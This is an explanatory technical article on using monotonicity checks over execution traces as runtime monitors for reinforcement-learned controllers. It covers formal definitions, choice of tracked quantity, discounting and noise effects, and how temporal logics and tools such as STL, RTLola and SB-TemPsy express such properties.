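# Monotonicity over Time in Reinforcement-Learning Traces as a Runtime Check on Learned Controllers

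## Learned controllers, their traces, and what it means for a quantity to be monotonic

A controller is a program that repeatedly takes in measurements of a system and sets what the system does next, such as how hard a thruster pushes or how fast a server sends data. Engineers traditionally write the controller's rule by hand, but in reinforcement learning a computer finds it by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The learned rule is usually stored in a neural network, and it is much easier to record what it does than to prove that it behaves well in every situation. Some quantities in such a record ought to move in only one direction. For example, a docking robot's distance from its dock should shrink, and the work left in a task should not grow. A quantity that moves in only one direction is monotonic, and a simple program can check for steps at which it moves the wrong way. Runtime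 verification, control theory, statistics, robotics and computer networking each have versions of this check, often under different names.

### Policies, runs and traces

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, which supplies the basic vocabulary. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. An *action* is what the controller does in that state, and the model assigns a probability to each state that might follow. The *reward* is a number that scores the action taken in that state. A *policy*, or learned controller, is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Training searches for a policy that collects a high total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

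In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned policy to fly an Astrobee, a cube-shaped, fan-driven robot about 30 cm on a side, inside the International Space Station. According to *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), the policy observed the robot's errors in position and orientation relative to the goal, along with its linear and angular velocity. The policy's actions were a force and a torque. The reward was positive for approaching the goal and negative for moving fast.

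The exact reward matters here. In a companion paper, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, give the position term as

scale × (1 − tanh(error / g)),

where g is the error at which the robot's own software counts a manoeuvre as successful, 0.1 m for position. The term approaches its maximum as the error goes to zero. At half a metre it is below a thousandth of that maximum, so a small step towards the goal and a small step away from it earn almost the same. Nothing in this reward forbids the robot from backing off for a moment, and a policy that scores well on it need not bring the distance down at every step. Whether the distance does fall is a separate question, which the robot's record can answer.

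A *run* is one execution of the controller from a start state to an end; the reinforcement-learning literature also calls it an episode. A *trace* is the time-ordered record of one run: the states, the actions and any quantities computed from them. The *tracked quantity* is the single number, computed at each step of the trace, whose rise or fall is under examination. Consider a much simplified docking robot whose logged distance to its target, at ten successive moments, is

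10, 9, 9.2, 8, 7, 7.1, 6, 5, 5.5, 4.

The robot is plainly getting closer. It also moves the wrong way in three of its nine steps.

### The controller and its surroundings form one loop

What a policy observes depends on what it did earlier. A hard push now means a higher speed a moment later, which the policy must then handle. This matters for verification because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every single step and still violate safety when errors compound over a long run. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car approaching an obstacle. The car has not hit anything, so its present state is safe, but it may already be going too fast to brake in time. Inspecting only its latest action would show full braking, which is correct, and miss the mistake made many steps earlier.

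The surroundings can also change while the controller stays the same. Stewart and colleagues simulated Astrobee's ordinary, hand-designed controller on a half-metre move at three masses. The robot followed a smooth curve to the goal at its normal mass of about 9.1 kg and with 2 kg removed. With 7 kg removed, the same controller produced an oscillating path, on which the distance to the goal must rise at some point.

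A network may learn from data that another controller generated. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses networks trained on recordings made while a baseline controller kept the system stable. Once such a network influences the system, the system visits different states from those in the recordings, and the network's small errors shift the system's path further. Lippi studies supervised learning (learning from recorded examples), and the derivation holds only near an equilibrium, but the mechanism does not depend on how the network learned.

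A tracked quantity therefore depends on the whole control loop. If the docking robot's distance to the dock rises, the rise alone does not show whether the policy chose badly, the robot is lighter than its designers assumed, or a sensor is wrong.

### Non-increasing, strictly decreasing, and falling by a fixed amount

Write V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ for the values of the tracked quantity along a trace. There are three common requirements of increasing strength, and each must hold at every step t from 0 to n − 1:

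- *non-increasing*: Vₜ₊₁ ≤ Vₜ
- *strictly decreasing*: Vₜ₊₁ < Vₜ
- *falling by at least c each step*, for some fixed c > 0: Vₜ₊₁ ≤ Vₜ − c

For quantities that should rise, such as the share of a task already done, the inequalities are reversed, and the first requirement is that the quantity be *non-decreasing*. The docking trace gives the following results.

| Step | Distance | Change | Non-increasing? | Falls by at least 1? | Falls by at least 1.05? |
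|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 9 | −1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 9 → 9.2 | +0.2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 9.2 → 8 | −1.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 8 → 7 | −1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 7 → 7.1 | +0.1 | no | no | no |
| 6 | 7.1 → 6 | −1.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | 6 → 5 | −1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | 5 → 5.5 | +0.5 | no | no | no |
| 9 | 5.5 → 4 | −1.5 | yes | yes | yes |

A single failing step violates any of these requirements, so the trace fails all of them. The strict version fails at the same three steps as the non-increasing one because no two neighbouring readings are equal. If the sixth reading had been 7 instead of 7.1, step 5 would have passed as non-increasing but failed as strictly decreasing. In the last two columns, raising c from 1 to 1.05 increases the number of failing steps from three to six.

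The requirements also differ in whether they guarantee arrival. A robot that stops permanently at distance 7 can still have a non-increasing trace. Strict decrease rules out standing still, but it does not guarantee docking. For example, the distances 7, 6.5, 6.25, 6.125 and so on, with each fall half the previous one, decrease forever but stay above 6. Requiring a fall of at least c at every step does guarantee arrival. After t steps the distance is at most V₀ − ct, and since a distance cannot be negative, t cannot exceed V₀/c. Starting from 10 with c = 1, the robot must arrive within ten steps. The requirement must stop applying on arrival, because the distance cannot fall below zero. After nine steps such a robot would be at distance 1 or closer, whereas the robot in the table is still at 4.

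### Other things that go by the same name

Researchers also use "monotonic" for two properties that are easy to confuse with a quantity's movement over time within one run.

One kind of monotonicity is an action-direction property, which requires a policy's action to move a given way, or at least not the opposite way, when one of its inputs rises. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) includes the example of a network controller that should lower its sending rate when the measured bandwidth is lower. Testing this means feeding the policy two inputs that differ in bandwidth and comparing the outputs. No time passes between the two inputs, and neither has to occur in a run.

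The other concerns training. Lippi defines "monotonic descent" to mean that the loss (a measure of error, which training tries to reduce) falls with every update of the network's parameters, and shows that this happens if the learning steps are small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. The sequence here runs over successive versions of the network. In Lippi's setting the network keeps learning while the machine moves, so the two sequences advance together, and the tracking distance can rise for several steps even while the loss falls.

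None of these properties implies the others. A docking policy could push harder the further it is from the target, as it should, and its reward could have climbed smoothly throughout training. It could still overshoot when the robot carries a heavy load, and the docking trace would still contain the three rises.

### Property, monitor and instrumentation

Runtime verification checks whether a run of a system satisfies a stated requirement. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The first is to write down the *property*, the condition that separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. The second is to create the *monitor*, a program that reads a trace and reports whether it breaks the property. The third is *instrumentation*, which extracts the relevant readings from the running system and passes them to the monitor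 in order.

For the docking robot, the property could be that the distance never increases. The monitor then only has to store the previous reading, compare it with the new one, and raise an alarm if the new one is larger. Most of the practical difficulty is in the instrumentation, because the sensors and position-estimating software give the monitor only an estimate of the true distance.

The Astrobee flight used all of these parts to check a different property, that the position error stayed below a set threshold. During the first docking attempt the error exceeded the threshold, and the software automatically switched from the learned policy to the baseline controller, which held the robot in place. A second attempt succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from the available data but suspect a problem with localisation, the robot's estimate of where it is. If they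 are right, a measurement problem triggered the alarm. An error that creeps upwards while staying below the limit would pass this threshold check but fail a monotonicity check.

The same three steps can apply to learning itself. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) presents monitors that estimate whether an algorithm has gathered enough experience, using an invented police-patrol scheduler as the example. The traces cover the learning phase, so a good verdict is about how well the algorithm has learned its environment and does not certify any later run.

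A monitor can work during a run (online) or on a stored trace afterwards (offline). An online monitor would raise its first alarm on the docking robot at the third reading, 9.2, while there was still time to stop or hand over control. It has to be fast, and it cannot use later readings. An offline monitor can go through the whole trace in either direction, so it could report all three rises and that the robot ended up much closer, but it runs too late to prevent any damage.

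Online verdicts are also asymmetric. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) argues that a monitor needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. After the readings 10 and 9, the verdict on the claim that the distance never increases is inconclusive, because the next reading may break it. After 9.2 the claim is false, and no later progress can change that. If no reading breaks the claim, it can be confirmed only once the run is over, and only for that run.

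### Checking runs and proving properties

A monitor checks only the runs it observes, while static verification tries to cover every possible run by analyzing a model of the controller and its environment before the system runs. One common method starts from all possible starting states and computes a region that must contain every state the system can reach after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, no run of the model can reach one.

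An experiment by Kresse and colleagues shows how far the two approaches can disagree. They sampled 1,000 runs of a learned controller for a simulated car and saw no unsafe behaviour, but their verifier did not certify the controller and flagged a possible violation after three steps. The experiment does not show which of two explanations is right. The sampled runs may have missed a rare failure. If a controller failed in 0.3% of runs, 1,000 independent runs would still include no failures about one time in twenty. Or the verifier may have been too conservative, because it deliberately computes regions larger than the set of states the car can reach. Changing the controller's action in 39 small cells of the state space was enough to certify it. In the same study, all three controllers for a simulated docking task were also certified after repairs, which altered less than 0.001% of the cells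 in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour.

These certificates concern staying out of unsafe states. Proving that a quantity falls everywhere requires a suitable function of the state. That function is called a certificate when its required behaviour along every run would prove safety or stability.

Monitoring is useful partly because proofs of this kind are not always available. Kresse and colleagues work with systems that have few state variables and name larger systems as the most important open challenge. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for any method that reasons about whole runs. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) say in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal safety verification of physical systems under computer control is feasible only for small instances. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for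 RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes the same obstacle in computer networks, where the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. A monitor avoids this growth because it follows a single run and needs no model of the system.

A proof also holds only for the model it assumes. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring even proved properties, partly because the proof may rest on assumptions about the environment that can be confirmed only while the system runs. A proof for a 9.1 kg Astrobee would not cover the same robot if it were 7 kg lighter, but an onboard monitor would read the distances the lighter robot actually produced.

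## Choosing a quantity that ought to rise or fall

The docking robot's distance to its target rose at three of its nine steps. Whether any of those rises should trigger an alarm depends on the reason for expecting the distance to fall. Some quantities can move only one way because of physics or because of how a program counts them. For others, someone has proved the direction, or it follows because the quantity is the policy's remaining cost. Often the only ground is a designer's hunch that the quantity would move that way in a good run. These grounds run from strongest to weakest, but a stronger ground does not always make a check more useful.

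### Bookkeeping and physics

A count of collisions so far cannot fall, because the program only adds to it. A robot's fuel level cannot rise unless someone refuels it. If a log shows 8.0, 7.9, then 8.1 kg of fuel, the likely causes are a faulty gauge, log entries in the wrong order or an unrecorded refuelling, not the policy. Such checks are an easy way to test the instrumentation before relying on it for anything else. They are little help in judging control, since a robot flying away from its dock also burns fuel.

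An engineer can easily create this kind of monotonicity by accident. Suppose the engineer logs the closest distance so far, instead of the present distance, to get rid of the three rises. The docking trace becomes 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4. This quantity cannot rise whatever the robot does, so checking that it is non-increasing is pointless.

### Ranking functions

A ranking function assigns each state of a program a number that has a lower bound and falls at every step. Computer scientists use these functions to prove that programs terminate. If the numbers are non-negative integers, each step lowers the value by at least 1, so the current value is an upper bound on the number of steps left.

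Consider a robot that scans three shelves of ten boxes each. Scanning a box takes one step, and so does moving to the next shelf. The number of boxes left on the current shelf is a poor choice, because it falls to 0 and then jumps back to 10. A better one is

11 × (shelves not yet started) + (boxes left on the current shelf).

This quantity starts at 11 × 2 + 10 = 32 and falls by exactly 1 at every step. When the robot moves to a new shelf, the first term falls by 11 and the second rises by 10. The robot therefore finishes in 32 steps (30 scans and 2 moves).

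Finding such a function by hand is difficult for complicated programs. *Neural Termination Analysis* (Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert, 2021) trains a neural network on recorded runs of a program so that the network's output falls along them, then uses symbolic reasoning to check that it falls in every possible run. Such a check is essential because a function that falls along the recorded runs could still rise in others. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) also trains ranking functions on sampled runs, using random choices for the system's inputs.

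Once there is a proof that the quantity cannot rise, a rise in a live run means that a reading is wrong or one of the proof's assumptions has failed. For example, somebody may have put an unscanned box back on the shelf.

### The cost still to be paid

Most learned controllers come without a ranking function, but training often produces a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. With the sign reversed, it becomes a cost-to-go: the total cost that the policy will pay from that state onwards. Suppose for now that chance plays no part and that no step has a negative cost. If the present step costs c, then

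V(now) = c + V(next), so V(next) = V(now) − c.

The cost-to-go falls by exactly the cost paid. If it is 10 and the step costs 2, it is 8 afterwards.

Under any policy with a finite cost-to-go, even a bad one, the cost-to-go falls at each step by exactly c, the cost of that step. For example, if a clumsy policy takes 200 steps to dock, at a cost of 1 each, its cost-to-go falls by 1 per step from 200 to 0. The lowest cost-to-go that any policy could achieve is more informative, though usually much harder to compute. It also falls by exactly c under an optimal policy, but after a poor action it falls by less than c, or rises, and the shortfall is the extra cost caused by that action.

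Reinforcement learning usually discounts later costs, multiplying them by a factor g below 1 for every step of delay. The equation becomes

V(now) = c + g × V(next), so V(next) = (V(now) − c) / g.

Dividing by g pushes the value back up. It falls only if (V(now) − c) / g is less than V(now), which rearranges to

c > (1 − g) × V(now).

With g = 0.9 and V(now) = 10, the value falls only if the step cost is more than 1. If the cost is 2, the next value is 8 / 0.9, or about 8.89. If the cost is 0.5, the value rises to 9.5 / 0.9, or about 10.56, even though everything went exactly as predicted.

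Rises like this occur when low-cost steps come before high-cost ones. With g = 0.9, three steps costing 0, 0 and 10 have values of 8.1, 9 and 10 before the drop to zero. Assigning a cost of 1 to every step until arrival prevents these rises, because the discounted total always stays below 1 / (1 − g). The value is then 6.51 with ten steps left and 6.13 with nine. The fall is much smaller far from the goal, though. With 100 steps left it is about 0.00003, which even slight noise would hide.

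A rise caused by discounting can still be a correct warning. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses a system with a single variable x. The next x is 2x + u, where u is the controller's push, and each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy brings x to zero only if the discount factor g is above 1/3. The paper's formula implies that at g = 0.9 the policy multiplies x by about 0.42 at each step, and the value falls. At g = 0.3 it multiplies x by about 1.08, so x moves away from zero and the value rises. The policy is still optimal, because such heavy discounting makes future costs too small to justify a harder push.

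In other systems the rise is harmless. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable example in which the optimal controller is stable, meaning that it brings the system back to its target, for every g above 0.12. But c exceeds (1 − g)V in every state only if g is at least 0.97. When g is between these two values, the value does not fall from some states, even though the system will still settle at its target. Both groups add a correction term to the value function to obtain a form of Lyapunov function, a certificate of stability.

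### Chance and inaccurate critics

If the next state depends partly on chance, V(now) equals the cost of the step plus the average next value, discounted if necessary. Even without discounting, only the average has to fall. Suppose V is 10 and the step costs 1. The next value might be 6 with probability 3/4 and 18 with probability 1/4. The average is 9, as it should be, but the value rises by 8 one time in four.

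*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) derives a continuous-time counterpart of the condition on c for problems with both discounting and randomness. For the value to fall on average far from the target, the running cost there must exceed the discount rate times the value by a sufficient margin. When outcomes are random, a single rise is weak evidence of a violation, with or without discounting. The monitors in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore raise an alarm only when there is enough statistical evidence of one.

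In practice V is also only an estimate, from a network called the critic. If each estimate can be off by up to e in either direction, the difference between two of them can be off by up to 2e. For example, if the true value falls from 5 to 4.8 and the critic is accurate to within 0.2, its output could rise from 4.8 to 5. A constant error would cancel out, but there is no reason to expect the error to be constant. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) explains how training a policy against an approximate critic can lead to systematic overestimates of reward, and measures the effect on simulated robots.

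Errors matter most near the target, where little cost remains and each decrease is small. The error bounds in Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, can leave a region around the target where no decrease can be certified. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a learned value to detect when a robot has lost progress, handles noise in that value by averaging several networks, smoothing their output over a window and varying the alarm threshold during the run.

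### Distance to the goal

Distance to the goal usually has only a hunch behind it, and the hunch fails as soon as something is in the way. Suppose a robot moves in one-metre steps towards a goal 3 m to the east, and a wall forces it to go 4 m north, 3 m east and 4 m south. Here are its straight-line distance and the length of the shortest open path, before the first step and after each one:

| Steps taken | Straight-line distance (m) | Path length left (m) |
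|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 11 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 7 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.12 | 5 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0 |

The robot makes no mistakes, yet its straight-line distance rises four times in a row. A robot that drove up to the wall and stopped would do better on this measure because its distance would never rise. *DRPA-MPPI* (2025) describes the same problem in control. Straight-line distance guides a robot well around small or convex obstacles, but around other obstacles it can leave the robot stuck, unable to make the necessary detour. A monitor that uses this distance would flag the robot that escapes but not the one that is stuck.

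*ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated drone in 24,000 scenes, and in 28.1% of them the shortest route was more than twice the straight-line distance. The drone starts without a map and builds one from its camera, treating unexplored space as open. Its estimate of the remaining path therefore jumps up when a new wall comes into view, even if the drone is flying sensibly. A monitor can separate the effect of the movement from that of the map update by computing the path length from both the old and the new position on the latest map. Any rise that remains is due to the movement.

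A robot without a map might use a learned distance instead. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two learned distances on 2,336 pairs of positions for which heading straight for the goal conflicts with the shortest route. Moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first move on 70.9% of the pairs with the better distance and 64.7% with the other. Both distances reflected the walls to some extent, but each would have favoured a wrong move on the remaining pairs.

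Even the true path length is not always the right quantity to monitor. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the fastest route may deviate from the shortest one. A robot that corners badly at speed may arrive sooner by taking wider turns, so estimated time to arrival is a better choice for it.

The training software already computes reward per step, but this quantity need not be monotonic, even during a good flight. Gao and colleagues reward their drone with 10 points per metre of progress, so at 1 m/s it receives 0.5 points for the 0.05 m it covers in each step. Passing 0.8 m from a pillar brings a penalty of 0.2, which reduces the reward to 0.3. The reward returns to 0.5 once the pillar is behind the drone, and on arrival the drone receives another 100 points.

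### Quantities that should improve over training

Other quantities ought to rise from one version of the policy to the next. The textbook example is the value of each state in policy iteration, counted here as reward so that higher is better. Policy iteration alternates between computing these values for the current policy and switching, in each state, to the action that looks best according to them.

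*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) outlines why this cannot lower the value of any state. Taking the new action once and then following the old policy is worth at least as much as following the old policy throughout. The same reasoning applies to taking the new actions for two steps, then three, and so on, until the new policy has replaced the old one.

The argument needs accurate values for every state, but neural networks only approximate them. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) gives an example with four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3. A policy that always moves right spends 89% of its time in state 3 and about 0.1% in state 0. If the approximation weights each state by how often the policy visits it, errors at state 0 hardly count, and state 0 wrongly gets a higher value than state 1. The next policy, chosen using these values, always moves left. By symmetry, the one after that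 always moves right, so the method alternates between two suboptimal policies. With equal weights on all four states, the method finds the optimal policy in two iterations.

Performance also sometimes drops during ordinary deep reinforcement learning. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) ran PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on seven simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds each. They tested each successive policy from 500 starting states. Their measure of degradation is 0 if the latest policy is the best so far and 1 if it is no better than the average so far. The median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on a walking task. An alarm triggered by every drop would therefore go off in many normal training runs.

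In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) recover part of the guarantee. They constrain the value estimates so that none can fall from one iteration to the next, and prove that each estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value. The true value can still drop, but not below the estimate. Their neural-network version enforces the constraint only approximately, through a penalty during training.

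The learning monitors of Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho do not require anything to be monotonic. They check three properties, which the police-patrol example illustrates with 18 states:

- *Quality of learning* concerns how uncertain the estimated value of the current policy is. In the example, the estimated bias must be below 5% of the value and the standard deviation below 2%, in every state.
- *Distance to optimal policy* is the ratio of the current policy's value to an estimate of the best achievable value. The monitor computes a 95% confidence interval for this ratio. The example requires the lower end to be at least 50% and the upper end at least 70%.
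- *Time to learn* is a rough upper limit on the number of state transitions needed to evaluate a policy after a change. The monitor's estimate in the example was 62, and the values converged after about 30.

The time-to-learn example also shows that a decrease predicted by theory can be uneven in practice. If every update covered all the states, the difference between successive value estimates would shrink to at most 62.5% of its previous size each time. A real run visits some states more often than others, and the plotted differences shrink overall but sometimes rise. The method requires a finite number of states and actions, so it does not yet cover the continuous states and actions common in robotics.

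### A short test for a candidate

Before building a monitor, an engineer can ask three questions about the candidate quantity.

The monitor must be able to compute the quantity during the run. Straight-line distance needs only a position estimate, while path length needs a map. The number of steps left in the run would be ideal, but it is known only after the run ends.

*Does it depend on more than the clock?* *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that on one set of robot tasks, elapsed time alone would have flagged every failure and about 10% of the successful runs. A likely explanation is that successful runs end early and failed ones continue to the time limit. After a correction for this effect, elapsed time did no better than chance. A similar problem arises when a discounted cost-to-go is repaired by multiplying it by g once for every step taken. The product never rises as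 long as costs are not negative, but it shrinks partly because time is passing. In the example where the value rose from 10 to 10.56, the product falls from 10 to 9.5. A simple safeguard is to compute the quantity for a robot that is standing still. If it keeps falling, it depends at least partly on elapsed time.

The quantity should move the wrong way when the controller fails in ways that matter, and recordings of failed runs are the best way to check this. A docking robot's distance to the dock would rise if the robot drifted away or turned back. But the distance would fall at every step if the robot flew into the dock at full speed, so catching that failure requires a separate check on speed.

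## Stating the property exactly and checking it on a trace

Suppose an engineer is tracking the docking robot's distance to its target. The requirement "the distance never rises" is still too vague to program. To write it as a formula, the engineer must decide whether the distance may stay level, whether the monitor should compare each reading with only the previous one or with all earlier ones, and what it should do with the first reading, which has nothing before it.

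### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for properties of sequences. It takes statements that are true or false at a single moment, such as "the robot is touching the dock", and adds operators that refer to other moments:

- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later moment.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later moment.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next moment.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that.

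For example, G(touching → F stopped) means that whenever the robot touches the dock, it stops then or later.

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, use a version of this logic with arithmetic, in which x′ stands for the value of x at the next moment. In that notation, the requirement that a tracked quantity V never rises is

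G(V′ ≤ V).

Replacing ≤ with < requires a strict decrease, and V′ ≤ V − c requires a fall of at least c at each step. The last reading has no next value, and Winkler and colleagues count the missing comparison as true, so a trace does not fail merely because it ends.

*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) looks back to the previous value instead and uses the opposite rule, so a comparison with a missing value is false. A formula that compared every reading with the previous one would then fail at the first reading of every trace, so it has to start at the second. All of these formulas concern one trace at a time, but an action-direction property compares a policy's responses to different inputs, so it needs a formula that covers several traces.

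### Comparing two readings in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) adapts temporal logic to measured quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements compare a number with a constant, and its operators can carry time limits. If the docking robot's ten readings are numbered 0 to 9, G[4,9](distance < 8) requires the distance to stay below 8 from reading 4 through reading 9. The docking trace satisfies this formula, even though the distance rises twice in that period.

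The formula misses those rises because each basic statement uses values from only one instant. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues conclude in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that STL cannot express a monotonic rise or fall, which requires comparing two instants. The formula cannot use a "next" operator to compare them either. Bartocci and colleagues point out that STL does not have one, because continuous time has no next moment.

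Some STL tools offer operators called "rise" and "fall", but these have a different meaning. In *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a rise occurs when a condition changes from false to true. With the condition "distance is at least 5.2", only the docking robot's move from 5 to 5.5 counts as a rise. The moves from 9 to 9.2 and from 7 to 7.1 do not, since both start and end above 5.2.

The simplest solution is to compute the change from the previous reading beforehand and treat it as another measured quantity. "Never rises" then becomes G(change ≤ 0), which any STL tool can check. Many of these tools also compute a robustness value, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula. For G(change ≤ 0), this is minus the largest change, so the docking trace scores −0.5. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses robustness in a runtime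 monitor for a learned controller, together with conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding prediction errors. But the score depends only on the worst step. A robot that retreated by 0.2 fifty times in a row would score −0.2, a better score than the docking robot's −0.5.

Another solution is to use a more expressive logic. STL* adds an operator that stores the value at one instant for later comparison. Signal first-order logic can refer to instants directly, as in "for all times i and j, if i comes before j, then V(j) ≤ V(i)". Signal first-order logic can express every type of property that Boufaied and colleagues consider, but the computation needed for checking grows extremely fast with the length of the formula and trace, and they found no tool for it.

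Stream languages avoid the problem because they let a monitor refer to earlier values. An example in Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues (2026), *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries*, warns an aircraft that is close to an obstacle and getting closer. To do so, it compares the present distance with the last one. Reversing the comparison gives a monitor for the docking robot in the same language, RTLola:

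```
input distance : Float64
trigger distance > distance.last(or: distance) "Distance rose"
```

The part in brackets supplies a default for the first reading, which has no predecessor. Here the monitor compares the first reading with itself, so it raises no alarm. A poorly chosen default can cause a false alarm. An example specification in *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) raises an alarm if a drone's altitude changes by more than 10 between readings, and uses 0 as the default. If the monitor starts while the drone is already at 50, it computes a change of 50 and raises an alarm immediately.

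### Falls, spikes and oscillations

A brief bump and a continuing swing in V both violate G(V′ ≤ V), so a violation alone does not show which one occurred. The taxonomy by Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues separately defines several shapes that an engineer might want to distinguish.

A *spike* is a peak between two valleys, described by its width, slopes and amplitude. Its two sides can differ in height. In the docking trace, the peak at 9.2 is 0.2 above the valley before it and 2.2 above the valley after it. If the amplitude is the larger of the two heights, as in the taxonomy's worked example, the trace's three spikes have amplitudes of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.5. They rise 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 above the valleys before them, so the spike with the largest rise has the smallest amplitude. For a quantity that should fall, the height above the preceding valley is the more useful measure.

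An *oscillation* is a repeated swing between peaks and valleys. It is damped if no swing is larger than the one before. A robot settling at its dock might pass through distances of 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The distance rises twice, but the swings shrink from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. An engineer who expects some overshoot could therefore check that the swings never grow, instead of checking that the distance never rises.

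A *fall-time* property requires a quantity to come down to a target value within a given time, optionally without rising on the way. SB-TemPsy, the language and trace checker presented by Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, in *Trace-Checking Signal-based Temporal Properties*, has a pattern for monotonic falls that reads almost like English:

```
distance falls monotonically reaching 4
```

Unlike "never rises", the exact definition requires a strict fall, so two equal readings violate it. But it applies only until the quantity first reaches the target. The docking trace therefore satisfies the pattern with a target of 9, which it reaches at its second reading, before any of its three rises. The original definition also leaves the first reading out of the monotonicity comparison, so a trace of 10, 11, 9, 8 would satisfy the pattern with a target of 8. A later version includes the first reading,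 so that trace violates it.

In a test on 101 requirements for a satellite's onboard software, SB-TemPsy could express 98, compared with 59 for STL. Two of the three exceptions involved counting how often a pattern occurred. The third compared a signal's values at two consecutive instants, which SB-TemPsy could not do because it had no way to refer to the previous value.

The speed test of SB-TemPsy covered 217 combinations of traces and requirements, each run ten times with a two-hour limit per run. SB-TemPsy reached a verdict in 87% of the 2,170 runs. The check took 48.7 seconds on average, plus about 6 seconds to prepare the trace. About 99% of the completed runs took less than 10 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of that average. The runs that exceeded the limit all involved cause-and-effect requirements or periods that began or ended with an event. Checking for a monotonic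 fall is faster, because the time grows only in proportion to the length of the trace. On the requirements that STL could also express, the STL tool Breach finished every run and averaged 0.01 seconds, against about 85 seconds for SB-TemPsy's completed runs. An engineer who only needs to check that a signal never rises would probably do better with a difference signal and an STL tool.

A verdict of "violated" does not show the engineer where to look in the trace. *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, a follow-up study by Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, defines 34 common causes of violations, each with supporting data from the trace. If a required spike is missing because the signal only increased, for instance, the study's tool returns the signal's lowest and highest readings. The tool was tested on satellite traces containing 438,224 records on average. It finished within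 one minute for about 84% of the combinations of traces and violated requirements, and in those cases it almost always found a cause.

### What a monitor can conclude before the run ends

SB-TemPsy works on finished traces. For runs still in progress, Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts, with two in place of "inconclusive":

- *permanently satisfied*: the property holds now and will hold however the run continues
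- *currently satisfied*: the property holds now, but some continuation would break it
- *currently violated*: the property does not hold now, but some continuation would satisfy it
- *permanently violated*: the property does not hold now, and no continuation can change that

The table applies them to "the distance never rises" and "the distance is eventually below 1".

| Readings so far | Never rises | Eventually below 1 |
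|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| 10, 9, 9.2 | permanently violated | currently violated |
| All ten readings, ending at 4 | permanently violated | currently violated |
| All ten readings, then 0.8 | permanently violated | permanently satisfied |

During the run, readings can refute "never rises" but cannot confirm it. A single reading of 0.8 confirms "eventually below 1", which can be refuted only if the run ends with no reading below 1. With a deadline, refutation can come sooner. "Below 1 within nine steps" is permanently violated at the tenth reading, which is 4, whether or not the robot keeps flying.

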